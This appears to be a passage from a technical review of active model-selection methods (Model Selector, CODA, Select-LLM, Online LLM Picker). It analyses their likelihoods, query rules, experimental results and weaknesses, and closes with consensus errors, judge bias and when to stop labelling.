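Okanovic and colleagues set ε without any labels. They take the class that most models predict as the correct label, or draw a label in proportion to the models' votes if there are many classes. Then they simulate the selection process on these made-up labels and keep the ε that finds the best model fastest. The chosen values ranged from 0.36 to 0.50 and were never more than 0.01 from those chosen with real labels. The value was 0.50 for a set of gas sensor readings that had drifted away from the models' training data. At 0.50 the posterior never changes, so the method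 selects examples at random.

Model Selector's theoretical support is the guarantee for greedy selection in *Sequential Information Maximization*. This guarantee weakens as the error rate ε approaches one half, and the tuned value of ε is close to one half, so the experiments are better evidence for the method.

The experiments covered 18 collections of models, more than 1,500 in all. Each run drew a pool, usually of 1,000 examples, and defined the best model as the most accurate one on that pool. The experimenters counted the labels each method needed to find the best model in every run. Model Selector needed up to 94.15% fewer labels than the strongest alternative, which was usually labelling the examples on which the models' votes were most evenly split. On one ImageNet collection, it needed 74% fewer than random choice and 69% fewer than *margin sampling*, which labels the examples where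 the two most popular classes are closest in votes.

Finding the winner in every run is a strict test, since a model can win by one example in 1,000. Such a lead matters if the biologist only wants to classify those 1,000 photographs, but it means little for new ones. If two models differ on a tenth of all examples, the gap between their accuracies typically varies by about 1 percentage point from one pool of 1,000 to another.

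Model Selector saves labels less reliably when a nearly best model will do. To find a model within 1% of the best, it needed between 72% fewer and 24% more labels than the strongest alternative. To find one within 5%, it needed more labels on at least ten of the 18 collections. Okanovic and colleagues reply that many models are that close to the best, so selecting one isn't much of an achievement. But a user who would be happy with any of those models has little need for the method.

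### CODA: a confusion matrix for each model

Model Selector uses each label only to update how likely each model is to be the best. But a model that mistakes one wolf for a dog may well mislabel other wolves too. Kay and colleagues' method, CODA, accounts for this by giving each model a *confusion matrix*, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each entry is the probability of that prediction given the true class. The idea comes from a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, first used to combine doctors' opinions about patients.

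CODA works in four steps:

1. Build a prior from the consensus. The program adds up all the models' predicted probabilities for each example and takes the class with the highest total as its provisional label. Comparing a model's predictions with these labels gives a first estimate of its confusion matrix. CODA mixes this with a default in which every model is right half the time on each class.
2. Compute the probability that each model is the best.
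3. For each unlabelled example, work out how these probabilities would change after each possible label. Select the example with the largest expected fall in their entropy.
4. Get the label and, for each model, add a small amount to the matrix entry for the true class and the class that the model predicted. Then return to step 2.

For step 2, let fₖ(x) be the probability density of model k's accuracy and Fⱼ(x) the probability that model j's accuracy is at most x. Then

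P(k is best) = ∫ fₖ(x) × Π Fⱼ(x) dx, with the product over all the other models j.

The query is therefore informative about which model wins, and the details of the confusion matrices are nuisance parameters.

CODA's version of fₖ is questionable. A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the separate classes, weighted by how common they are. CODA instead averages the probability distributions of those accuracies, which gives the distribution of the model's accuracy on one randomly chosen class. Suppose two classes are equally common and one model is known to be right on 90% of the first and 50% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so it is worse than a model known to be right on 72% of both, but CODA's formula gives each model a 0.5 probability of being the best.

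CODA also gives each label little weight. A label adds only 0.01 to a matrix entry, while the default part of the prior alone contributes 4 per class, so a hundred labels from one class carry a quarter of the weight of that default. Kay and colleagues say that small updates make the method more stable.

They tested it on 26 tasks in classifying images and text, with the same settings throughout. Their main measure was the gap in accuracy between the chosen model and the best one, in percentage points, added up over the first 100 labels. A total of 100 therefore means an average gap of 1 point. CODA had the lowest total on 18 tasks. The table shows two of these and three on which it did badly:

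| Task | Random choice | Most divided predictions | Active testing | Model Selector | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, with models adapted from paintings | 364.8 | 224.0 | 215.6 | 293.4 | 2.4 |
| Small images, with weak models | 410.6 | 629.7 | 399.9 | 567.2 | 58.7 |
| Clip art, with models adapted from sketches | 228.2 | 224.6 | 162.0 | 38.1 | 432.4 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 140.9 | 13.3 | 76.7 | 125.3 | 318.6 |
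| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 368.1 | 169.5 | 239.8 | 207.8 | 2226.7 |

The choice of queries explains little of the large lead in the first row, because the model ranked highest under CODA's prior was already within 0.1 points of the best before any examples were labelled. When Kay and colleagues removed the consensus from the prior, early results got much worse. When they kept CODA's matrices but selected the examples with the most divided predictions instead of the most informative ones, the results were usually somewhat worse but sometimes better. So CODA's advantage comes at least as much from its model of how classifiers err as from choosing queries by information gain.

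Model Selector and the "most divided" rule each won three of the eight tasks that CODA lost. CODA did worse than random choice on four. On CoLA, its choice was within 0.4 points of the best model after 50 labels but 56 points behind after 100, because it had switched to a model that gives every sentence the same label. Kay and colleagues attribute this to very unequal classes combined with very biased models. CODA overestimates how balanced the classes are, so it misjudges a model that does well on only one of them. The error was in the opposite direction on CivilComments, where CODA at first underrated the best model, which is right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one.

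Model Selector did worse than random choice on eight of the 26 tasks. The savings reported for it are in the number of labels needed to pick the best model every time, whereas the 26-task comparison measures how good the chosen model is when there are few labels, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. With only five runs per task, chance also has a large effect on some of the comparisons.

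### Select-LLM: answers in free text

A language model's answer to an open question isn't right or wrong in the way that a class label is. Annotators write a reference answer, and a metric scores how similar the model's output is to it. ROUGE-L, for example, counts the words that two texts share in the same order. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, turn any such metric into a likelihood. If m(x) is the output of model m for the question x, y is the reference answer and s is the similarity, their method, Select-LLM, assumes that

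p(y | x, m) = exp(s(y, m(x)) / τ) / Z.

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly each answer counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. After each reference answer, the method multiplies each model's probability by exp(s(y, m(x)) / τ) and rescales. The model with the highest total similarity so far is therefore the most probable. With a metric that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, this update is the same as Model Selector's with a factor of e^(1/τ). A τ of 2 gives a factor of 1.65, which corresponds to an ε of 0.38.

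The exact mutual information would need a sum over every possible reference answer. Durmazkeser and colleagues replace it with something that depends only on the models' outputs, in three steps:

1. They start from the quadratic approximation to mutual information described earlier, which adds up the squared differences between pairs of models' predictions, each divided by p(y | x).
2. They treat the difference between two probabilities as proportional to the difference in similarity, s(y, m(x)) − s(y, m′(x)).
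3. They represent each text as a vector of length 1, with the similarity of two texts equal to the inner product of their vectors. If the reference answer could point in any direction, the average squared difference in step 2 is proportional to 1 − s(m(x), m′(x)).

The rule that results is to choose the question with the lowest value of

Σ p(m) × p(m′) × s(m(x), m′(x)), summed over all pairs of models.

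The rule selects the question on which the likely best models disagree most. For exact-match metrics, the sum is the probability that two models drawn from the posterior give the same answer, so the rule is closely related to query by committee.

### Testing the derivation

The likelihood gives every conceivable text some minimum weight, so Z is infinite unless someone limits the list of possible references. The update also treats Z as the same for all models and questions, although a bland output that slightly resembles many possible references should have a larger Z than a specific one.

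Step 2 is accurate only if differences in similarity are small compared with τ. When similarity rises from 0 to 1 with τ = 3, the exponential rises from 1 to 1.40 and its straight-line approximation rises to 1.33. With τ = 0.1, the exponential rises to about 22,000 and the approximation to 11. The experiments used τ from 0.1 to 4, with 0.1 on six of the 23 datasets.

Step 3 requires the similarity of two texts to be the same in either order. BLEU, the metric for the translation datasets, can change with the order because it measures what share of the output's phrases occur in the reference and then penalises short outputs. If it counts only single words, the output "the cat" scores 0.61 against the reference "the cat sat", and swapping the two gives 0.67. A reference answer also probably cannot point in every direction, since most texts are not plausible answers to the question.

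There is a gap in the algebra as well. Step 1 divides each squared difference by p(y | x), which gives unlikely responses more weight. By step 3 the paper is multiplying by p(y | x), which gives them less, and it doesn't explain the change. To see the effect, suppose ten models are equally probable, the metric is exact match and τ is very small. On one question the models split five against five. On another, seven agree and the other three each give a different answer:

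| Question | Mutual information (bits) | Divided by p(y given x) | Multiplied by p(y given x) | Final rule's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five against five | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Seven agree, three differ | 1.36 | 6.0 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The second question is more informative, but changing the weights reverses the order, so the final rule selects the first. Keeping the original weights wouldn't have been better in general, because with deterministic candidates they don't distinguish a lopsided split from an even one.

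Either weighting in the unexplained step leads to the same kind of rule, because step 3 treats all directions alike and so discards the weights. Multiplying by p(y | x) has the advantage that the weights add up to 1 for every question, so the constant in step 3 needn't vary between questions. When τ is large, all responses are about equally likely and the weights hardly matter. When τ is small, the rule is better understood as a sensible measure of disagreement than as an approximation to mutual information.

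Durmazkeser and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation where they could compute the mutual information exactly. Each "text" was a string of eight zeros and ones, so there were only 256 possible references. In each of 10,000 runs per setting, they ranked 100 random questions by the rule and by mutual information. The rank correlation between the two was at least 0.995. The rule's top question was always the most informative one with two models, and it was in 84 to 92% of runs with five to 20 models. In almost all the other runs, it was among the five most informative.

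These results are good, but the case was easy. The check used τ = 1, at which no response can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another, and this limited how far off the approximations could be. Twelve of the 23 real datasets used a smaller τ. The check also computes the mutual information from the same assumed likelihood, so it can't test whether real reference answers follow that likelihood.

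Select-LLM also has no term for response noise, because the assumed likelihood makes the noise the same for every question. In practice, the noise varies between questions. If a question is so hard that every model guesses, their outputs will differ widely and the rule will rank it highly. But if all the guesses are wrong, an exact-match metric gives every model zero and the posterior does not change.

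### Savings on 23 datasets

The experiments used stored outputs from 156 language models, with 8 to 31 candidates for each dataset. The tasks included mathematics, summarising, translation and questions about images. Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest alternative to find the best model in every one of 1,000 runs. The smallest reduction was on translation from Russian and the largest was on news summaries. To find a nearly best model, with tolerances from 0.1% to 1%, it needed fewer annotations in 68 of 69 comparisons and 0.45% more in the other.

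On 17 datasets, the strongest alternative to Select-LLM was to choose the questions on which the models agree least, without any updating. It was ahead of Select-LLM on six datasets, for at most the first 16% of the annotations. Durmazkeser and colleagues explain that Select-LLM begins with the most contested questions, so its early success depends on whether the best model gets those right.

A wrong choice made early can be much worse than the best model. At the point where Select-LLM found the best model in 70% of runs on a set of school mathematics problems, one run in 20 ended with a model at least 14.4% worse than the best. The corresponding gap for every alternative was 2.6% or less. Across all datasets and four such points, Select-LLM had the smallest gap in 64 of 92 comparisons. However, 23 of the 92 are at the point where it finds the best model in every run, so its gap there is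 zero by definition. It had the smallest gap in 41 of the other 69.

Tuning τ works much like tuning ε, but uses a model's average similarity to all the models' outputs in place of its real score. On film reviews this gave τ = 0.1 with an exact-match metric, so one correct answer multiplies a model's odds by about 22,000. The method still needed about 60% fewer labels than the alternatives to find a nearly best model, even though this seems a far worse overreaction than a factor of 9. This is probably because the posterior only guides the choice of questions, while the final decision depends on average scores. When one model has almost all the probability, the rule picks questions on which that model differs from the runner-up. This resembles Chernoff's procedure of testing the leader against its closest rivals.

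Durmazkeser and colleagues did not compare their method with Model Selector or CODA, although both could handle at least the tasks with a fixed set of answers. The language models they tested are also from 2024 or earlier, so we don't yet know how many annotations the method would save when choosing among current ones.

### Questions that arrive one at a time

All three methods assume that the investigator has the whole pool at the start. A company that answers customers' questions as they come in has to decide on the spot whether to pay for a reference answer. Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, developed Online LLM Picker for this case. It takes each model's output in turn as if it were the reference and calculates how much the candidates' losses would vary, weighted by their current probabilities. The chance of requesting the real reference is

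q = the larger of (highest variance × posterior entropy / log of the number of models) and a minimum that falls over time.

If the outputs give no variance, q is zero. Multiplying by the entropy makes requests rarer as one model becomes more likely to be the best. When the method gets a reference, it divides each model's loss by q, so questions that were less likely to be selected count for more. This corrects the bias from choosing the data, as LURE does for a pool, and the minimum on q keeps the weights from becoming very large.

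In tests on ten datasets with over 130 models, Online LLM Picker found the best model with up to 71.67% fewer annotations than the best alternative method. In 40 comparisons where a nearly best model was enough, it needed fewer annotations in 33, the same number in five and more in two. At the loosest tolerance, which accepted any model within 2.5% of the best, it saved annotations on only five of the ten datasets. As with Model Selector, the advantage is greatest when the user needs the very best model.

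### Shared errors and unreliable judges

The models' consensus can stand in for the truth only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose nine of ten candidates are versions of the same original model and share its errors. The consensus is then whatever those nine predict, so when they are wrong and the tenth is right, the tenth's answer is counted as a mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which uses agreement between language models to pick answers to reasoning problems, likewise predicts that the independence of the models' errors decides whether this works.

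In each of their 18 collections, Okanovic and colleagues picked the model that best matched the consensus labels, and it was 1 to 16 percentage points less accurate than the actual best model. The same labels were good enough for setting ε, which needs only a rough estimate of how much the models disagree. CODA is more vulnerable to errors in the consensus because its prior ranks the models by their agreement with it, and only real labels can overturn that ranking.

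A method that queries only examples on which the candidates disagree will never find the errors they all share. These errors don't change which candidate is best, but they can make even the best one too inaccurate to use. Labelling a small random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the best candidate's accuracy, and so shows whether it is good enough.

The labels may be wrong too. Durmazkeser and colleagues assume a reliable source of reference answers and exclude human preferences and language-model judges, which can be biased and inconsistent. Random errors mainly increase the number of labels needed. If a tenth of the yes/no labels in the two-model example were wrong, the better model would seem to win 58% of the disagreements instead of 60%, and the investigator would need about 1.6 times as many labels to be equally sure.

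A judge with a systematic bias is more dangerous, because if it shares one candidate's mistakes, it will mark them as correct, and further labels will only strengthen the wrong conclusion. Active selection may make this worse, since the examples candidates disagree on are often hard, and a judge is more likely to be wrong on hard examples. It would be sensible to use some of the labelling effort saved to have experts check the judge's answers to the selected questions.

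### When to stop labelling

Model Selector, CODA and Select-LLM all run until the budget is used up. Stopping once one model reaches a posterior probability of 99% would be a mistake, because the constants that make these methods efficient also distort the probabilities. On the gas sensor data, where ε is 0.5, Model Selector's posterior would still be uniform even with the entire pool labelled. On the film reviews, Select-LLM's posterior could put almost all of its probability on one model after a single label.

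For accuracy on a fixed pool, the investigator can use simple counting instead. Let L be how many more correct predictions the leader has than a rival so far, and u the number of unlabelled examples on which the two predict differently. The rival can't gain more than u, so if L is greater than u for every rival, no further label can change the winner. In the two-model example, this happens after about 84 labels if the investigator labels only disagreements. An investigator who accepts a model within 1 percentage point of the best can stop when u − L is 10 or less, after about 75 labels. With a hundred candidates, the rule may require labels for much of the pool, but it needs no likelihood, tuning or assumption about how the models' errors are related.
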